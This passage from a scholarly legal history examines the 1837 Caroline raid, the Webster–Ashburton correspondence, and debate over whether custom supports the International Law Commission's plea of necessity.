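On the night of 29 December 1837, a British force rowed across the Niagara River, boarded the American steamboat Caroline at a wharf in New York State and set it on fire. At least one American died in the raid. The Caroline was inside a country at peace with Britain, whereas the Torrey Canyon, the sealing schooners and the Estai were outside any state's territory when foreign forces acted against them. The British and American governments argued about the raid for nearly five years. Their letters contain the most quoted statement of when a state may use force on another's territory without consent, but lawyers still disagree about whether it describes self-defence or necessity.

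### The rebels on Navy Island

On 4 December 1837, the newspaper editor William Lyon Mackenzie led about 500 armed men in a march on Toronto, the capital of the British colony of Upper Canada, in what is now southern Ontario. The militia dispersed them three days later without losing a man, and a smaller rising further west soon collapsed. Mackenzie escaped across the Niagara River to Buffalo, New York, where sympathisers held public meetings and gathered arms and volunteers to invade the colony.

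In the middle of the month the invaders occupied Navy Island, Canadian territory about 600 yards from the Canadian shore. Most of them were Americans, including their commander, Rensselaer Van Rensselaer of Albany. *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty*, an annotated edition of the main letters of 1841 and 1842, records an American marshal's report that the camp had grown from 200 or 300 men to about 1,000. They fired cannon, some of it from New York State's arsenals, at the Canadian side.

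Sir Francis Bond Head, the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, reported that the shots had gone through a house where militiamen were staying and killed a horse under its rider, but done no other harm. The shelling was therefore less of a danger than the growing armed force, which might cross the last 600 yards.

The Caroline helped that force to grow. The 71-foot steamer belonged to William Wells of Buffalo. The current made Navy Island hard to reach in rowing boats, and in late December workers cut the Caroline out of the ice in Buffalo harbour. On 29 December its master, Gilman Appleby, raised the American flag and took it down the river. It landed men and freight on Navy Island and went on to Schlosser, a landing place on the American shore with a storehouse and a tavern. It made two more trips to the island that afternoon, and the crew chained it to the wharf at Schlosser at about 6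 p.m. Appleby later admitted that the freight had included a six-pounder cannon.

### The raid

Colonel Allan McNab commanded the British forces at Chippawa, on the Canadian shore opposite. His orders were to act only defensively and to do nothing that the American government could fairly call a breach of neutrality. On 28 December he learned that the rebels had hired the steamer, and decided to take or destroy it if it began working for them. The next day he asked Andrew Drew, a Royal Navy commander, whether this was possible. Drew answered that nothing would be easier, and McNab told him, "Well, then, go and do it." Head warmly approved the raid three days later, though he had not ordered it.

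Seven boats set out late that evening, and five of them, with about 45 men, reached the steamer at Schlosser after first looking for it at Navy Island. When the sentry demanded the countersign, Drew said he would give it once he was on board. The Caroline held ten crew and 23 men who, according to Appleby, had asked to sleep there because the tavern was full. The raiders drove them ashore within minutes. The current was too strong to tow the steamer across the river, so they set it alight and let it drift towards Niagara Falls.

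The burning ship sank a mile or two upstream of the falls, as the historian Watt (1931) points out in *The case of Alexander McLeod*. Many accounts wrongly say it went over them.

Estimates of the number of deaths also fell on investigation. Appleby first swore that twelve people were missing, and Drew reported that his men had killed five or six of the enemy. Watt regards only one death as proved, that of Amos Durfee, an American who was shot through the head and left on the dock. *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty* reprints an account that adds a cabin boy known as "Little Billy". The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, later suggested that an American bullet had killed Durfee, because Drew had told his men not to bring firearms. Drew himself said only that if anyone had brought them, he had not known. Three raiders were wounded, two badly.

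### Could the American authorities have stopped the steamer?

Britain had complained about the invasion before the raid. On 13 December Head wrote to Governor William Marcy of New York about the meetings in Buffalo, but received no answer. He later sent a messenger to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, but the messenger had not returned by the time Drew's boats left Chippawa.

Nobody seems to have asked the Americans to hold the Caroline, although McNab had an opportunity on the day of the raid. The acting federal attorney in Buffalo had heard a rumour that Canadian troops had landed on Grand Island, American territory. He sent a judge to ask McNab about it, with a letter promising that the authorities would make every effort to restrain their citizens. McNab replied that the rumour was false and that such a landing would go directly against his government's instructions. He also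 complained that the Caroline had loaded supplies for the rebels in full view of American officials. But he did not ask the attorney to detain the steamer or warn that he might attack it, and hours later he sent his men to the American shore.

A request to American officials would probably have failed, since they had warrants for the men on Navy Island but could not serve them. A federal attorney who investigated afterwards reported, with "deep regret and mortification", that a militia regiment on Grand Island had looked on while others fired at Canada from the same island. Early in January, New York sent its commissary-general to recover the state's cannon from the rebels. McNab postponed his own attack on Navy Island to allow the attempt, but Van Rensselaer put the commissary-general off, and he gave up. In March 1838 Congress passed a stronger law against private military expeditions,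 which suggests that officials had lacked the powers they needed in December.

So the British had good reason to think that no American would stop the steamer that night, but it is less clear that they needed to go to Schlosser to stop it themselves.

### The first letters, 1838

On 5 January 1838 the American secretary of state, John Forsyth, told Fox that the destruction of property and the "assassination" of American citizens in New York had caused "the most painful emotions of surprise and regret". He said his government would demand redress.

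Fox answered on 6 February, before London could have sent him instructions. He justified the steamer's destruction by its "piratical character" and by "the necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". He argued that the ordinary laws of the United States were not being enforced along the frontier, and that this had driven the Canadians to destroy the enemy's vessel wherever they might find it. Forsyth replied a week later that even if Fox's facts were right, they did not justify an attack on American territory.

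The American minister in London, Andrew Stevenson, presented the formal demand to Palmerston on 22 May. He valued the steamer and other lost property at about $5,000. He denied that the people on board were pirates, since they had joined one side in what he called a civil war. Even if they had been pirates, he said, it was for the United States to punish them on its own soil.

Stevenson also conceded that a state could enter neutral territory in a case of extreme necessity, provided the danger was imminent and involved "impending destruction". Convenience, ordinary defence and retaliation were not enough, and the state that entered had to prove its case. These conditions make up most of the test for which Daniel Webster became famous three years later.

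Stevenson thought the raid failed the test because it achieved nothing except to anger people along the border. He had a point, since the rebels stayed on Navy Island for about another two weeks. But losing the steamer must have made it harder to supply and reinforce them, and a defensive measure can be useful without ending the danger at once.

Palmerston acknowledged the note in June and promised to consider it. According to the International Law Commission, the lawyers his government consulted advised that the raid was justified because it was "absolutely necessary as a measure of precaution". This sets a lower standard than Stevenson's, because a state can take precautions against a danger that is still some way off.

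Britain did not give the United States a formal answer for three years and three months. Watt thinks Palmerston hoped the Americans would drop the matter if nobody reminded them. Palmerston explained the delay by saying that both governments saw no good in a formal refusal and that his silence had made the answer obvious.

### The arrest of Alexander McLeod

On 12 November 1840, New York officers arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, at Lewiston and charged him with murder and arson for his supposed part in the raid. He had been five or six miles away on the night of the raid.

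Fox demanded McLeod's release on the ground that the raid had been a public act, for which only the British government could answer. Forsyth replied that no one authorised to speak for Britain had ever told the United States this. That was technically true, though his own government had treated the raid as a public act when it demanded redress from Britain. In March 1841 Fox formally repeated the demand to Webster, the new secretary of state. *Debate*, a chapter of Forcese's book on the affair, quotes Fox as saying that civilised nations did not hold individuals responsible for military enterprises that their government had ordered or approved. Palmerston told Fox to leave Washington if New York executed McLeod.

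Webster accepted the British argument but could not act on it, because New York, not the federal government, was holding McLeod. The state's supreme court refused to release him. President John Tyler was so worried that, according to Fox, the British minister, he threatened to withhold Fox's passport if McLeod was executed, to keep him in Washington until London had heard the American explanation. In October 1841 a jury in Utica took twenty minutes to acquit McLeod. The next year Congress passed a law to cover such cases.

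The arrest matters to the precedent because it forced Britain to take official responsibility for the raid. A private attack by angry colonists would be weak evidence of what states may do. After March 1841, both governments agreed that the raid was Britain's act and could argue about whether it was lawful.

### Webster's test

Webster set out the American position in a long letter to Fox on 24 April 1841. Much of it defends the United States' record as a neutral and denies that Americans who joined a foreign rebellion were pirates. Near the end he wrote that Britain would have to prove that the necessity of self-defence had been "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

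This was only the first half of the test. Even if the emergency allowed the Canadians to enter the United States, Webster wrote, Britain had to show that they "did nothing unreasonable or excessive" once there. He then applied this to the raid in detail. Britain would have to prove:

- that it was impracticable or useless to warn the people on board;
- that the attackers could not wait for daylight;
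- that they could not try to separate the innocent from the guilty;
- that it would not have been enough to seize and hold the steamer.

Webster did not believe Britain could prove any such necessity.

Webster's test resembles the modern conditions in Article 25 in some ways, since "no choice of means" is close to "the only way" and the acting state must justify itself under both. But Webster's test is stricter about time, because it requires a necessity that leaves no time to deliberate, while Article 25 requires an imminent peril. Webster also did not ask whether the interest Britain was protecting outweighed the American interest it sacrificed.

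Tyler worded the exception differently in a message to Congress in December 1841, saying the United States could never concede to a foreign government the power to invade its territory, "except in a case of the most urgent and extreme necessity". He did not mention self-defence there, which later helped those who classify the case as one of necessity.

### Palmerston's refusal

Palmerston finally replied to Stevenson on 27 August 1841, a few days before leaving office. He called the raid "a justifiable act of self-defence" and refused any redress. He mocked the idea that the Caroline was an ordinary passenger boat, asking who would travel to an almost uninhabited island in the depth of winter. He said the commanders had attacked at once because any delay would have defeated their purpose, and at night because surprise would reduce the loss of life.

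His main legal argument was that Schlosser was no longer neutral. Either New York had knowingly let the invaders arm themselves from its stores, in which case Britain could "retaliate war for war", or it had lost control of its border districts, in which case Britain no longer had to treat them as neutral. The argument is ingenious but goes too far, because a government that cannot suppress an armed band in one district does not lose its rights there. If it did, a weak state would have less protection from its neighbours than a strong one. Governments make a milder version of this argument today when they claim a right to attack armed groups in states that are "unwilling or unable" to control them.

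### The settlement of 1842

In 1842 Britain sent Lord Ashburton to Washington to negotiate the border between the United States and Canada. He told London that without some settlement of the Caroline affair, the Americans might not want to settle anything else.

Webster sent him the April 1841 letter and Tyler's message on 27 July, with a short note. He wrote that the raid was a wrong because it had violated American territory, whether or not the Caroline's work was lawful. He added that Britain had never made amends or even apologised.

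Ashburton answered the next day and agreed that respect for the territory of independent nations was "the most essential foundation of civilization". He thought both sides accepted that "a strong overpowering necessity" could suspend this principle, for the shortest possible time and within the narrowest limits. The only question was whether the raid met that standard.

Ashburton argued that the attack met Webster's test. He asked Webster to imagine a man who stands on ground where you have no right to follow him and strikes at you with a weapon long enough to reach you, and asked how long you must wait for the authorities to help. By the end of December, he said, the rebels had twelve cannon on Navy Island, and the commander in Canada had no reason to expect any American to intervene. Ashburton even claimed that Drew had met the most demanding part of the test. Drew, he said, had set out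 to capture the steamer in British waters, discovered only when he rounded the island that it was on the other shore, and had "no moment left for deliberation".

Webster replied on 6 August. He welcomed the agreement on principle and restated his test in terms that Ashburton had accepted. He wrote that the governments differed only on whether the facts met it, and he did not concede that they did. But the president would make the violation "the topic of no further discussion" because the event was nearly five years old, Britain had declared that it intended no disrespect, and it had admitted violating American territory.

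#### What Ashburton regretted

Ashburton was careful to express regret without saying that the raid was wrong. He called the violation of territory "a most serious fact" and said his government would not want it to happen again. He regretted that the affair had disturbed good relations and, above all, that Britain had not offered "some explanation and apology" at the time.

In a private dispatch, he told his government that he had combined as much apology as he thought the case required with "a decided justification of what was done". He also had a practical reason to uphold the principle, because Canada had at least as much to fear from future border violations as the United States did.

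In his reply, Webster made Ashburton's concession sound larger by treating the regret as an admission that Britain had owed an explanation and apology from the start. Watt goes further, writing that Ashburton virtually conceded the redress Palmerston had refused. That seems too strong, because Ashburton defended the raid and promised no payment.

#### The owner's loss

The settlement gave Wells no compensation. Ashburton's letter originally included a paragraph on the subject, but he and Webster exchanged a version without it. *The Webster-Ashburton Treaty* prints the missing lines, in which Ashburton wrote that Britain "might perhaps" have paid for the boat if it had belonged to a citizen who was innocently using it to carry passengers. But he wrote that everyone knew it was part of the rebels' equipment, and that he had reason to believe British subjects owned at least part of the boat.

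Tyler had also separated Wells's loss from the injury to the United States. He thought Wells had most probably been carrying passengers for profit. If an investigation showed that Wells had sided with the rebels, the United States would not press his claim, but it would still object to the invasion of its territory.

While McLeod was in jail at Lockport in the winter of 1840–41, a public meeting persuaded Wells to sue him for damages. It is unclear whether Wells ever recovered anything from anyone. Wells's treatment is weak evidence on whether a state must pay when it acts out of necessity, because Ashburton refused to compensate him on the ground that he was not innocent.

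### Did the facts meet the test?

The British lawyer Phillimore discussed the legal questions raised by Tyler's message in *A letter to the Right Hon. Lord Ashburton* (1842). In a passage from 1842, quoted by Forcese, he described rebels with American artillery firing "day and night" at the British frontier while an American steamer supplied them. He challenged any impartial person to deny that destroying the steamer was self-defence.

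Forcese broadly agrees in *The Merits of the Case*. He quotes a late twentieth-century historian who concluded that the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements, but he finds it hard to see any real fault in the Canadians' conduct by Webster's test or the other standards of the period. He thinks the facts suggest that the American authorities could not suppress the rebels, so waiting for the Americans to act would have achieved little.

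According to the same chapter, the biggest weakness in the British case is that the Canadians could have waited for the Caroline's next trip into Canadian waters and attacked it there, which would not have involved international law. The steamer had crossed to Navy Island three times that day, and the crew expected to make more trips in the morning. Drew had originally meant to attack it at the island.

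Waiting would have let the steamer bring more men and arms, and in daylight the boats would have had to approach it near the rebels' cannon. Musket fire from the Canadian shore had already failed to stop it. But a lawful alternative can defeat a plea of necessity even if it is harder or more dangerous, and Britain never showed that waiting would have failed.

Ashburton's claim that Drew had no time to deliberate is weaker still. Drew first saw the steamer at about ten in the morning and spent part of the evening recruiting volunteers and borrowing cavalry swords. According to Drew, nobody knew that night whether the steamer was at the island or at Schlosser. But John Harris, a naval officer who had watched it all day, swore in 1838 that he saw it return to Schlosser at about five and let off its steam, and then went to report to his commander. If Harris was right, the British had several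 hours' warning that they might have to attack on American soil. Even by Drew's account, he could have turned back when he saw where the steamer was.

The British case is respectable because the danger from Navy Island was serious and American help was unlikely. But it probably fails Webster's standard, since the Canadians had some choice of means and most of a day to deliberate. Forcese is more persuasive in arguing that their conduct was reasonable than that the necessity was "instant, overwhelming".

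### Self-defence or necessity?

Lawyers commonly teach the Caroline as the classic case of self-defence, with good reason. Fox, Palmerston, Webster and Ashburton all used the term in their letters. The rebels had invaded British territory with cannon, and the steamer was helping them do it. On this reading, "necessity" in Webster's letter describes how urgent the danger must be before a state may defend itself, and is not a separate excuse. Lawyers still draw three limits on self-defence from the letter: the force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attack must be imminent.

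The International Law Commission takes the other view, writing in 2001 that the incident "really involved the plea of necessity", at a time when the law on force had a quite different basis from today's. The strongest argument for this view is that the United States had not attacked Britain. Self-defence explains why Britain could use force against the rebels, but not why the United States had to accept a raid on its territory. A plea of necessity does not depend on wrongdoing by the state that suffers. Ashburton's example of the man with the long weapon is similar, because the owner of the ground where the man stands has done nothing wrong.

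Some of the language also supports the International Law Commission. Tyler spoke of extreme necessity, and Ashburton wrote of cases in which "necessity which controls all other laws may be pleaded". British lawyers already knew of a plea of necessity that did not involve an attack by a foreign enemy. In 1832 Portugal had taken property from British subjects, despite a treaty, to supply troops who were suppressing disturbances at home. The Commission quotes the advice the British government received, that a treaty could give way if the safety or very existence of the state required it, but that the need had to be "imminent and urgent".

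Ashburton's deleted paragraph may be another clue. A state that exercises a right normally owes nothing for the damage, but one that pleads necessity may have to compensate an innocent victim. His remark that Britain might have paid an innocent owner fits necessity somewhat better, although governments also pay such claims out of goodwill.

The dispute is partly about categories that the people involved did not use. Britain was defending itself against the rebels, but it also needed an excuse for entering the United States, a neutral country. "Necessity" is the better modern name for that excuse. But the two governments had only armed attacks in mind, so their letters are much weaker evidence that a state may enter another's territory to stop a danger that involves no attacker, such as an oil spill or an epidemic.

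### What changed in 1945

The choice of category mattered less in 1837 because international law did not generally prohibit force. States could go to war, and they could use limited force in peacetime to defend their rights. Paddeu's *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness* explains that self-defence belonged to this peacetime law until the years between the world wars. States then began to outlaw force, and self-defence became an exception to the ban.

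The UN Charter made this arrangement treaty law in 1945. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council can authorise force in other cases. Both articles now reflect customary law.

A government that carried out the same raid today would plainly be using force. Its best defence would be self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, because an invasion by hundreds of men with cannon could well count as an armed attack. It would still have to show that self-defence allowed it to act on the territory of a state that had not sent the attackers, which governments and lawyers dispute. If it succeeded, it would not need to plead necessity. Paddeu explains that lawful self-defence does not breach the ban on force, and that Article 21 of the International Law Commission's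 Articles excuses the other breaches it causes, such as the intrusion on territory. If the defence failed, the International Court of Justice would normally find that the government had violated both the ban on force and the other state's sovereignty.

Necessity could not excuse the raid, because Article 26 rules out the plea for acts of aggression. A government might reply that a single raid by 45 men is too small to be aggression. The Commission left some room for this argument in its 1980 commentary, where it declined to decide whether necessity could cover a limited armed incursion that fell short of aggression.

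The 2001 commentary leaves much less room for pleading necessity to justify force. In paragraph 21 of its commentary on Article 25, the International Law Commission wrote that the plea is not meant to cover conduct that other rules of international law already regulate, and gave the use of force as a particularly important example. It said that Article 25 does not address whether states may intervene by force for humanitarian reasons without UN authority. The reasoning applies to raids of any size, because the UN Charter already specifies when a state may use force, and a state cannot add exceptions by pleading necessity.

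The Caroline therefore no longer supports a plea of necessity for an armed act on foreign soil, even though the original act was one. At most, it supports the plea for a non-forcible intrusion, such as sending unarmed agents across a border without permission to make a dangerous object safe. That would still breach the other state's sovereignty, but Article 25 could in principle excuse it. The letters of 1842 support this reading because the United States, whose territory Britain had violated, agreed in them that the inviolability of territory has exceptions. If an extreme emergency could justify an armed raid and the burning of a ship, it is reasonable to think it could justify a milder intrusion.

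This argument is limited because it extends to other dangers a principle that the two governments accepted for armed attacks, and the United States never agreed that Britain had met the conditions even in the Caroline case. The argument also works only if the new act is not a use of force, which is easy to decide when armed men board a ship but much harder when someone remotely disables a computer.

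## Whether these episodes prove a rule of law

None of the four episodes involved both a clear plea of necessity by the acting state and agreement by the affected state that the plea applied. They are treated as precedents mainly because the International Law Commission listed them in support of its own draft. Customary law may still recognise the plea, but the better evidence comes from other disputes and from governments' statements to the United Nations.

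### How the Commission assembled its precedents

The UN Secretariat did much of the early research in a survey published in 1978. The survey was about force majeure and "fortuitous events", but it also contained material on necessity because governments and tribunals had often confused these defences. The International Law Commission's annual report (1980) cited the survey for Russia's 1893 letter about the seals and for several disputes over unpaid debts. The report quoted the Russian minister's words about "absolute necessity" and "exceptional circumstances", but left out his comparison of Russia's position to force majeure and self-defence. This omission makes the letter look more like a plea of necessity than it was.

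Roberto Ago's study of necessity, also from 1980, led to draft Article 33. Most members of the International Law Commission supported the idea in that June's debate but disagreed about what the precedents showed. According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980), the chairman, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, objected that most of Ago's authorities had mentioned a defence of necessity without ever basing a decision on it. He also suspected that necessity was more a state of mind than an objective condition, and so hard for a tribunal to assess. Sir Francis Vallat, the British member, inferred that states generally accepted the principle, because in many disputes both governments had accepted it and argued only about whether it applied.

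Vallat's evidence deserves some weight, because a government facing an unwelcome plea of necessity has a reason to deny the principle if it can. But a government that expects to win on the facts may not bother to deny it, and may want to plead necessity one day.

The Commission also chose its examples in a way that favoured Vallat's conclusion. It said it would mainly cite cases in which nobody seemed to have seriously challenged the plea in principle. It gave little weight to the annexations and invasions for which governments had most notoriously claimed necessity, such as Austria's annexation of Krakow in 1846, because the modern ban on aggression rules out the plea there. The ban is a good reason not to extend the plea to invasions today, but cases chosen for their lack of objections cannot show how often states objected.

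In 1980 the International Law Commission called the Torrey Canyon case typical and said that necessity would have made the bombing lawful even if the owner had tried to stop it. In 2001 it only described what Britain had done and noted the absence of protest. Sloane points to other cautious wording in the 2001 commentary. The Commission introduced its precedents by saying that states had accepted the plea of necessity in principle, "or at least not rejected" it, and concluded that practice supported it only "on balance".

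The Commission was most tentative about the Estai, writing that necessity was "apparently in issue". It had some reason to think so, because Spain discussed possible justifications at length in its written argument to the International Court of Justice, but Spain did not mention draft Article 33. The Commission was much firmer about the Caroline, which is the least useful of the four today because the UN Charter now governs the use of force. Manton believes that custom recognises necessity but finds little support for it in these episodes.

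| Episode | International Law Commission | Manton |
|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon | 1980: lawful because of necessity; 2001: no legal justification offered, no protest | No support, because no state treated it as a legal question |
| Russian fur seals | 1980: affirms that the plea is valid | "Tentative support" |
| Estai | 2001: plea "apparently in issue" | Not relevant |
| Caroline | 2001: "really involved" necessity | Not relevant |

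### Sloane's case against Article 25

Sloane's article of 2012 is a detailed attack on the view that Article 25 merely wrote down existing custom. His argument has four main premises:

1. Officials who called an act "necessary" were not thereby making a legal plea of necessity.
2. When states did rely on necessity in the older cases, they were claiming a right to preserve the state itself, not to protect any essential interest.
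3. The International Court of Justice and the Commission cite each other, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.
4. No international tribunal upheld the plea on the merits before the twenty-first century.

He concludes that the older law offered only a narrow and temporary excuse to a state whose existence was in danger. He also concludes that Article 25 is at least partly new law, though he does not think this makes it bad law.

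The point about vocabulary is very strong against the Estai and the Torrey Canyon, where neither Canada nor Britain admitted a breach. Sloane makes a similar criticism of a 1934 debt dispute in which Bulgaria said it could not pay Greece in cash and offered another form of payment. The Commission thought both governments had recognised a principle of necessity. Sloane thinks Greece just wanted to be paid and did not care how. Manton also doubts that the case is relevant.

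A state can plead necessity without using the word if it claims that an emergency excuses conduct that would otherwise be a breach. Russia came closer to this in 1893 than Canada did in 1995, because the Russian minister at least compared the sealing ban to recognised legal defences.

The argument about survival matters most for the environmental cases, because if the older law protected only a state's existence, it could not have excused acts to protect beaches, seals or halibut. Early writers did allow a state in extreme need to take foreign property. The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel thought a nation without food could make its neighbours sell it some at a fair price, and take it by force if they refused. He also allowed a state in need to seize foreigners' ships, wagons and horses, provided it paid for their use if it could.

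Sloane finds the same high threshold in the *Russian Indemnity* award of 1912, but he reads the award too narrowly. The arbitrators asked whether payment would endanger the Ottoman Empire's existence "or seriously compromise its internal and external situation", and the second half of that test covers much more than survival. Sloane's claim that the Ottomans would probably have won under Article 25 is doubtful, because the tribunal found that they could have borrowed the money on reasonable terms, so missing the payment was not their only option.

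The best evidence that the plea of necessity extended beyond survival is from a hearing in May 1939 before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Belgium had sued Greece over an unpaid debt to a Belgian company. Greece's lawyer, Jean Youpis, argued that a state need not pay its debts if doing so would disrupt its essential public services. Belgium's lawyer replied that his government "would no doubt be in agreement" with the principle. Sloane regards this remark as cherry-picked from a long case, and points out that Greece also told the court that its very existence was at stake. Still, the creditor's own lawyer made the concession, and paying a debt could disrupt essential services such as schools and courts without threatening the state's survival.

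Sloane is right that the citations are circular. In the Danube dam case of 1997, the International Court of Justice cited draft Article 33 but no state practice to show that necessity was customary law. The Commission then cited the judgment in support of Article 25, and in 2004 the Court relied on both in its advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank. James Crawford, who was guiding the Articles through the Commission and had been Hungary's counsel in the dam case, told his colleagues that draft Article 33 had survived their debate "no doubt because" the Court had approved it almost word for word. Manton accepts that this is a poor way to establish custom, but replies that the rule may still be sound if enough state practice supports it independently of these citations.

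### Two opinions from the British government's own lawyer

Some of the strongest early support for the plea of necessity came from a lawyer for the affected state. In 1829 Mexico expected a Spanish attack and imposed an embargo to stop ships from carrying news to the Spanish squadron. It detained a British vessel, the Chichester, and Britain objected. But Herbert Jenner, Britain's Advocate General, who advised the government on international law, thought the detention was lawful. In a passage quoted by Sloane, he called self-preservation a nation's "first and paramount duty" and wrote that the law permitted any measure necessary to secure it, even if it infringed others' rights to some degree.

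Jenner also wrote the 1832 advice about Portugal, which had taken British property to supply its troops. The British consul general in Lisbon reported that Portugal claimed this right "under the plea of necessity", so Portugal apparently used the term as a legal defence. Britain did not do so in 1967, nor did Canada in 1995. The International Law Commission quotes Jenner's view that Portugal could take provisions for its army from British or Portuguese owners against their will. The Commission considers the case a particularly sound precedent because both sides agreed on the principle.

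The opinions are valuable because Jenner had no obvious reason to favour Mexico or Portugal. He also did not quite limit the plea to survival, since he wrote of measures necessary to Portugal's "safety, and even to the very existence of the State". But a legal adviser's opinion is weaker evidence than a government's statement to the other side, and Jenner wrote both opinions, drawing on Vattel each time. The Commission's 2001 commentary mentions only the Portuguese case.

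Both takings also happened on the acting state's own territory. Mexico and Portugal already had authority there and disputed only how far they had to respect foreigners' rights. Britain, Russia and Canada had no such authority over the foreign ships they bombed or seized on the high seas, and Britain had none at the wharf where the Caroline was moored. Jenner's advice therefore supports a plea of necessity where a state takes foreign property within its own borders, but it is much weaker support for overriding a flag state's authority at sea or entering another country.

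The Commission considered peaceful emergencies on foreign territory in 1980, but its example was hypothetical. A forest fire is burning on both sides of a border. The authorities on one side lack the time and means to put out their part, so the neighbouring state can save its own trees only by crossing over to fight the fire there. The example is persuasive, but it is not evidence of what states have done or accepted.

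### What tribunals have decided

Pinto complained that hardly anyone had decided a case on the basis of necessity. This is close to Sloane's fourth premise, and most of the older cases support it. The *Neptune* arbitration of 1797 concerned Britain's seizure of an American ship carrying provisions. According to Manton, the arbitrators recognised the plea of necessity in principle but rejected it on the facts.

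The *Orinoco* decision of 1905, about the French company's concession on disputed land, is hard to reconcile with the claim that no tribunal upheld the plea before this century. Venezuela had cancelled the concession because war was becoming imminent with Colombia, which claimed the land. The International Law Commission reports that the umpire, Plumley, held that Venezuela had acted lawfully in those exceptional circumstances, although the company was entitled to compensation. But the danger was war, which fits Sloane's view that the older plea protected the state's security. Sloane and Manton also disagree about another French claim against Venezuela, over a railway company, in which Manton thinks the tribunal accepted necessity and Sloane thinks it refused.

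Tribunals were openly sceptical of necessity shortly before the Danube dam judgment. In 1985 French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour. France later agreed with New Zealand to keep two of the agents on the Pacific atoll of Hao, but then removed them, citing medical reasons. In the arbitration, France pleaded force majeure and distress, not necessity. The tribunal still discussed necessity in its 1990 award, twice calling draft Article 33 "controversial" and writing that it "allegedly" authorised unlawful action.

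The tribunal quoted its president, Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, who had written that international law has no general defence of necessity, only particular rules for particular emergencies. One of his examples was a state suffering from famine, which may detain a foreign ship bound for another port and take its cargo if it pays adequate compensation. On this view, a state that destroys a leaking tanker has no defence unless a specific rule, such as the Intervention Convention of 1969, allows it. Manton replies that the president ignored many cases in which states had accepted necessity as a way to protect the state as a whole, not just people in distress.

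Four years later, a tribunal hearing a Libyan state company's claim against Burundi accepted that force majeure was part of customary law but declined to say the same of necessity. It added that Burundi would not have met the conditions for necessity. The International Court of Justice accepted necessity as customary law in 1997. None of these bodies needed to settle the question, because France had not pleaded necessity, and Burundi and Hungary would have failed the Commission's test whether or not it was custom.

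Since then, tribunals have mostly followed the Court. In the cases about Argentina's financial crisis, all the tribunals accepted necessity as customary law except one, which left the question open. Two tribunals hearing claims over farm invasions in Zimbabwe also accepted it, although they rejected the plea on the facts. These decisions make it likely that a future tribunal will hear the plea, but they are weaker evidence of what states believe. The American lawyer David Caron warned in 2002 that arbitrators would be tempted to treat the Commission's Articles like a treaty, because they are clear and come from a neutral source. Manton thinks almost all the Argentine tribunals did so.

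### When silence counts as acceptance

In 2018, the Commission adopted conclusions on how to identify custom. Under these conclusions, a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if the state could react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Its silence is not evidence of acceptance if it did not know about the act or had no time to respond.

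Other states were certainly in a position to react to the bombing of the Torrey Canyon, which was public and lasted three days. It is less clear that the destruction of a worthless wreck called for a reaction, and Britain had made no public claim of necessity for anyone to accept or reject. Liberia's silence therefore does not meet the 2018 test for evidence supporting the plea, and shows at most that Liberia tolerated the destruction of one wreck.

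Sloane thinks the Intervention Convention is evidence against a necessity rule, because states quickly wrote a treaty instead of leaving future spills to the judgment of individual governments. He is only partly right, since the Convention sets limits and requires consultation but still lets the coastal state decide to act without the flag state's consent.

The Commission drew a similar inference from silence in the case of Belgium's intervention in the Congo in 1960. Belgium sent paratroopers to the newly independent country to protect Europeans who it said were being held hostage, and its foreign minister told the Belgian Senate that the government was in "a situation of absolute necessity". The Congolese government called this a pretext for helping the province of Katanga to secede. The Commission noted that Security Council members argued about the facts and that nobody denied the principle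 of necessity. But the Congo had accused Belgium of aggression, and a state making so serious an accusation has little reason to also debate whether necessity can ever be an excuse.

Sarah Heathcote, an international lawyer who has written extensively on necessity, prefers another case to the Torrey Canyon. According to Manton, France destroyed a ship loaded with explosives outside its territorial waters, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that this was consistent with international law. This case has one advantage over the Torrey Canyon, because a court ruled on the legality of destroying the ship. But the judges did not mention necessity and found only that the French authorities had committed no fault for which the state would be liable. A French court's approval of French conduct also does not show that other states agreed.

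### What governments have told the United Nations

Heathcote also defends most of Article 25 as a statement of existing custom. According to Sloane, Heathcote excepts only the phrase about the interests of the international community as a whole. If she is right, a state protecting its own coast or fish stock has stronger support in custom than one claiming to act for the international community.

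Manton's main reply to Sloane is that critics have overlooked what states said about the Commission's drafts in the Sixth Committee, the legal committee of the UN General Assembly. Manton cites 38 governments that supported including necessity in 1980, at least implicitly, among them the United States, India, Japan, Brazil, Egypt and both German states. Many wanted strict limits or different wording, but they did not reject the defence.

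This is much better evidence than the four episodes, because governments from every region were discussing the plea itself. It is still not conclusive, because the International Law Commission describes its Articles as partly codification of existing law and partly "progressive development". A government that welcomed draft Article 33 may have thought it described existing law, or may simply have wanted such a rule. Manton tends to treat these two positions as the same.

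Few states opposed the defence. The Soviet Union said that it would undermine the whole law of state responsibility. Romania, Czechoslovakia and Bangladesh also objected, and Libya feared that colonial powers would use the defence to protect their interests against decolonisation. Russia later maintained the Soviet position. Britain also objected in 1998, warning the Commission of "very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations" if a state could depart from its obligations whenever it judged an interest essential.

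Britain's opposition to the plea is a problem for anyone relying on the four episodes, because Britain was the acting state in two of them and the affected state in a third. If British governments had seen the bombing of the Torrey Canyon as a use of the plea, we would expect Britain to have defended the plea 31 years later, or at least to have asked for a narrow version that covered leaking tankers. Canada, by contrast, was among the plea's 38 supporters in 1980, as was Spain. Canada therefore knew the plea well when it arrested the Estai in 1995, yet did not use it.

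In 2001 the General Assembly commended the Articles to governments and left open whether to turn them into a treaty. According to Manton, no state except Russia questioned the inclusion of necessity in the Assembly's later discussions, up to early 2016. This silence is better evidence than Liberia's, because governments had been given the text and had repeated opportunities to object. Several states have also relied on necessity in court or accepted it in principle when an opponent used it. Belgium, for example, invoked it in 1999 to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and Yugoslavia's lawyers replied that Belgium had not met the conditions.

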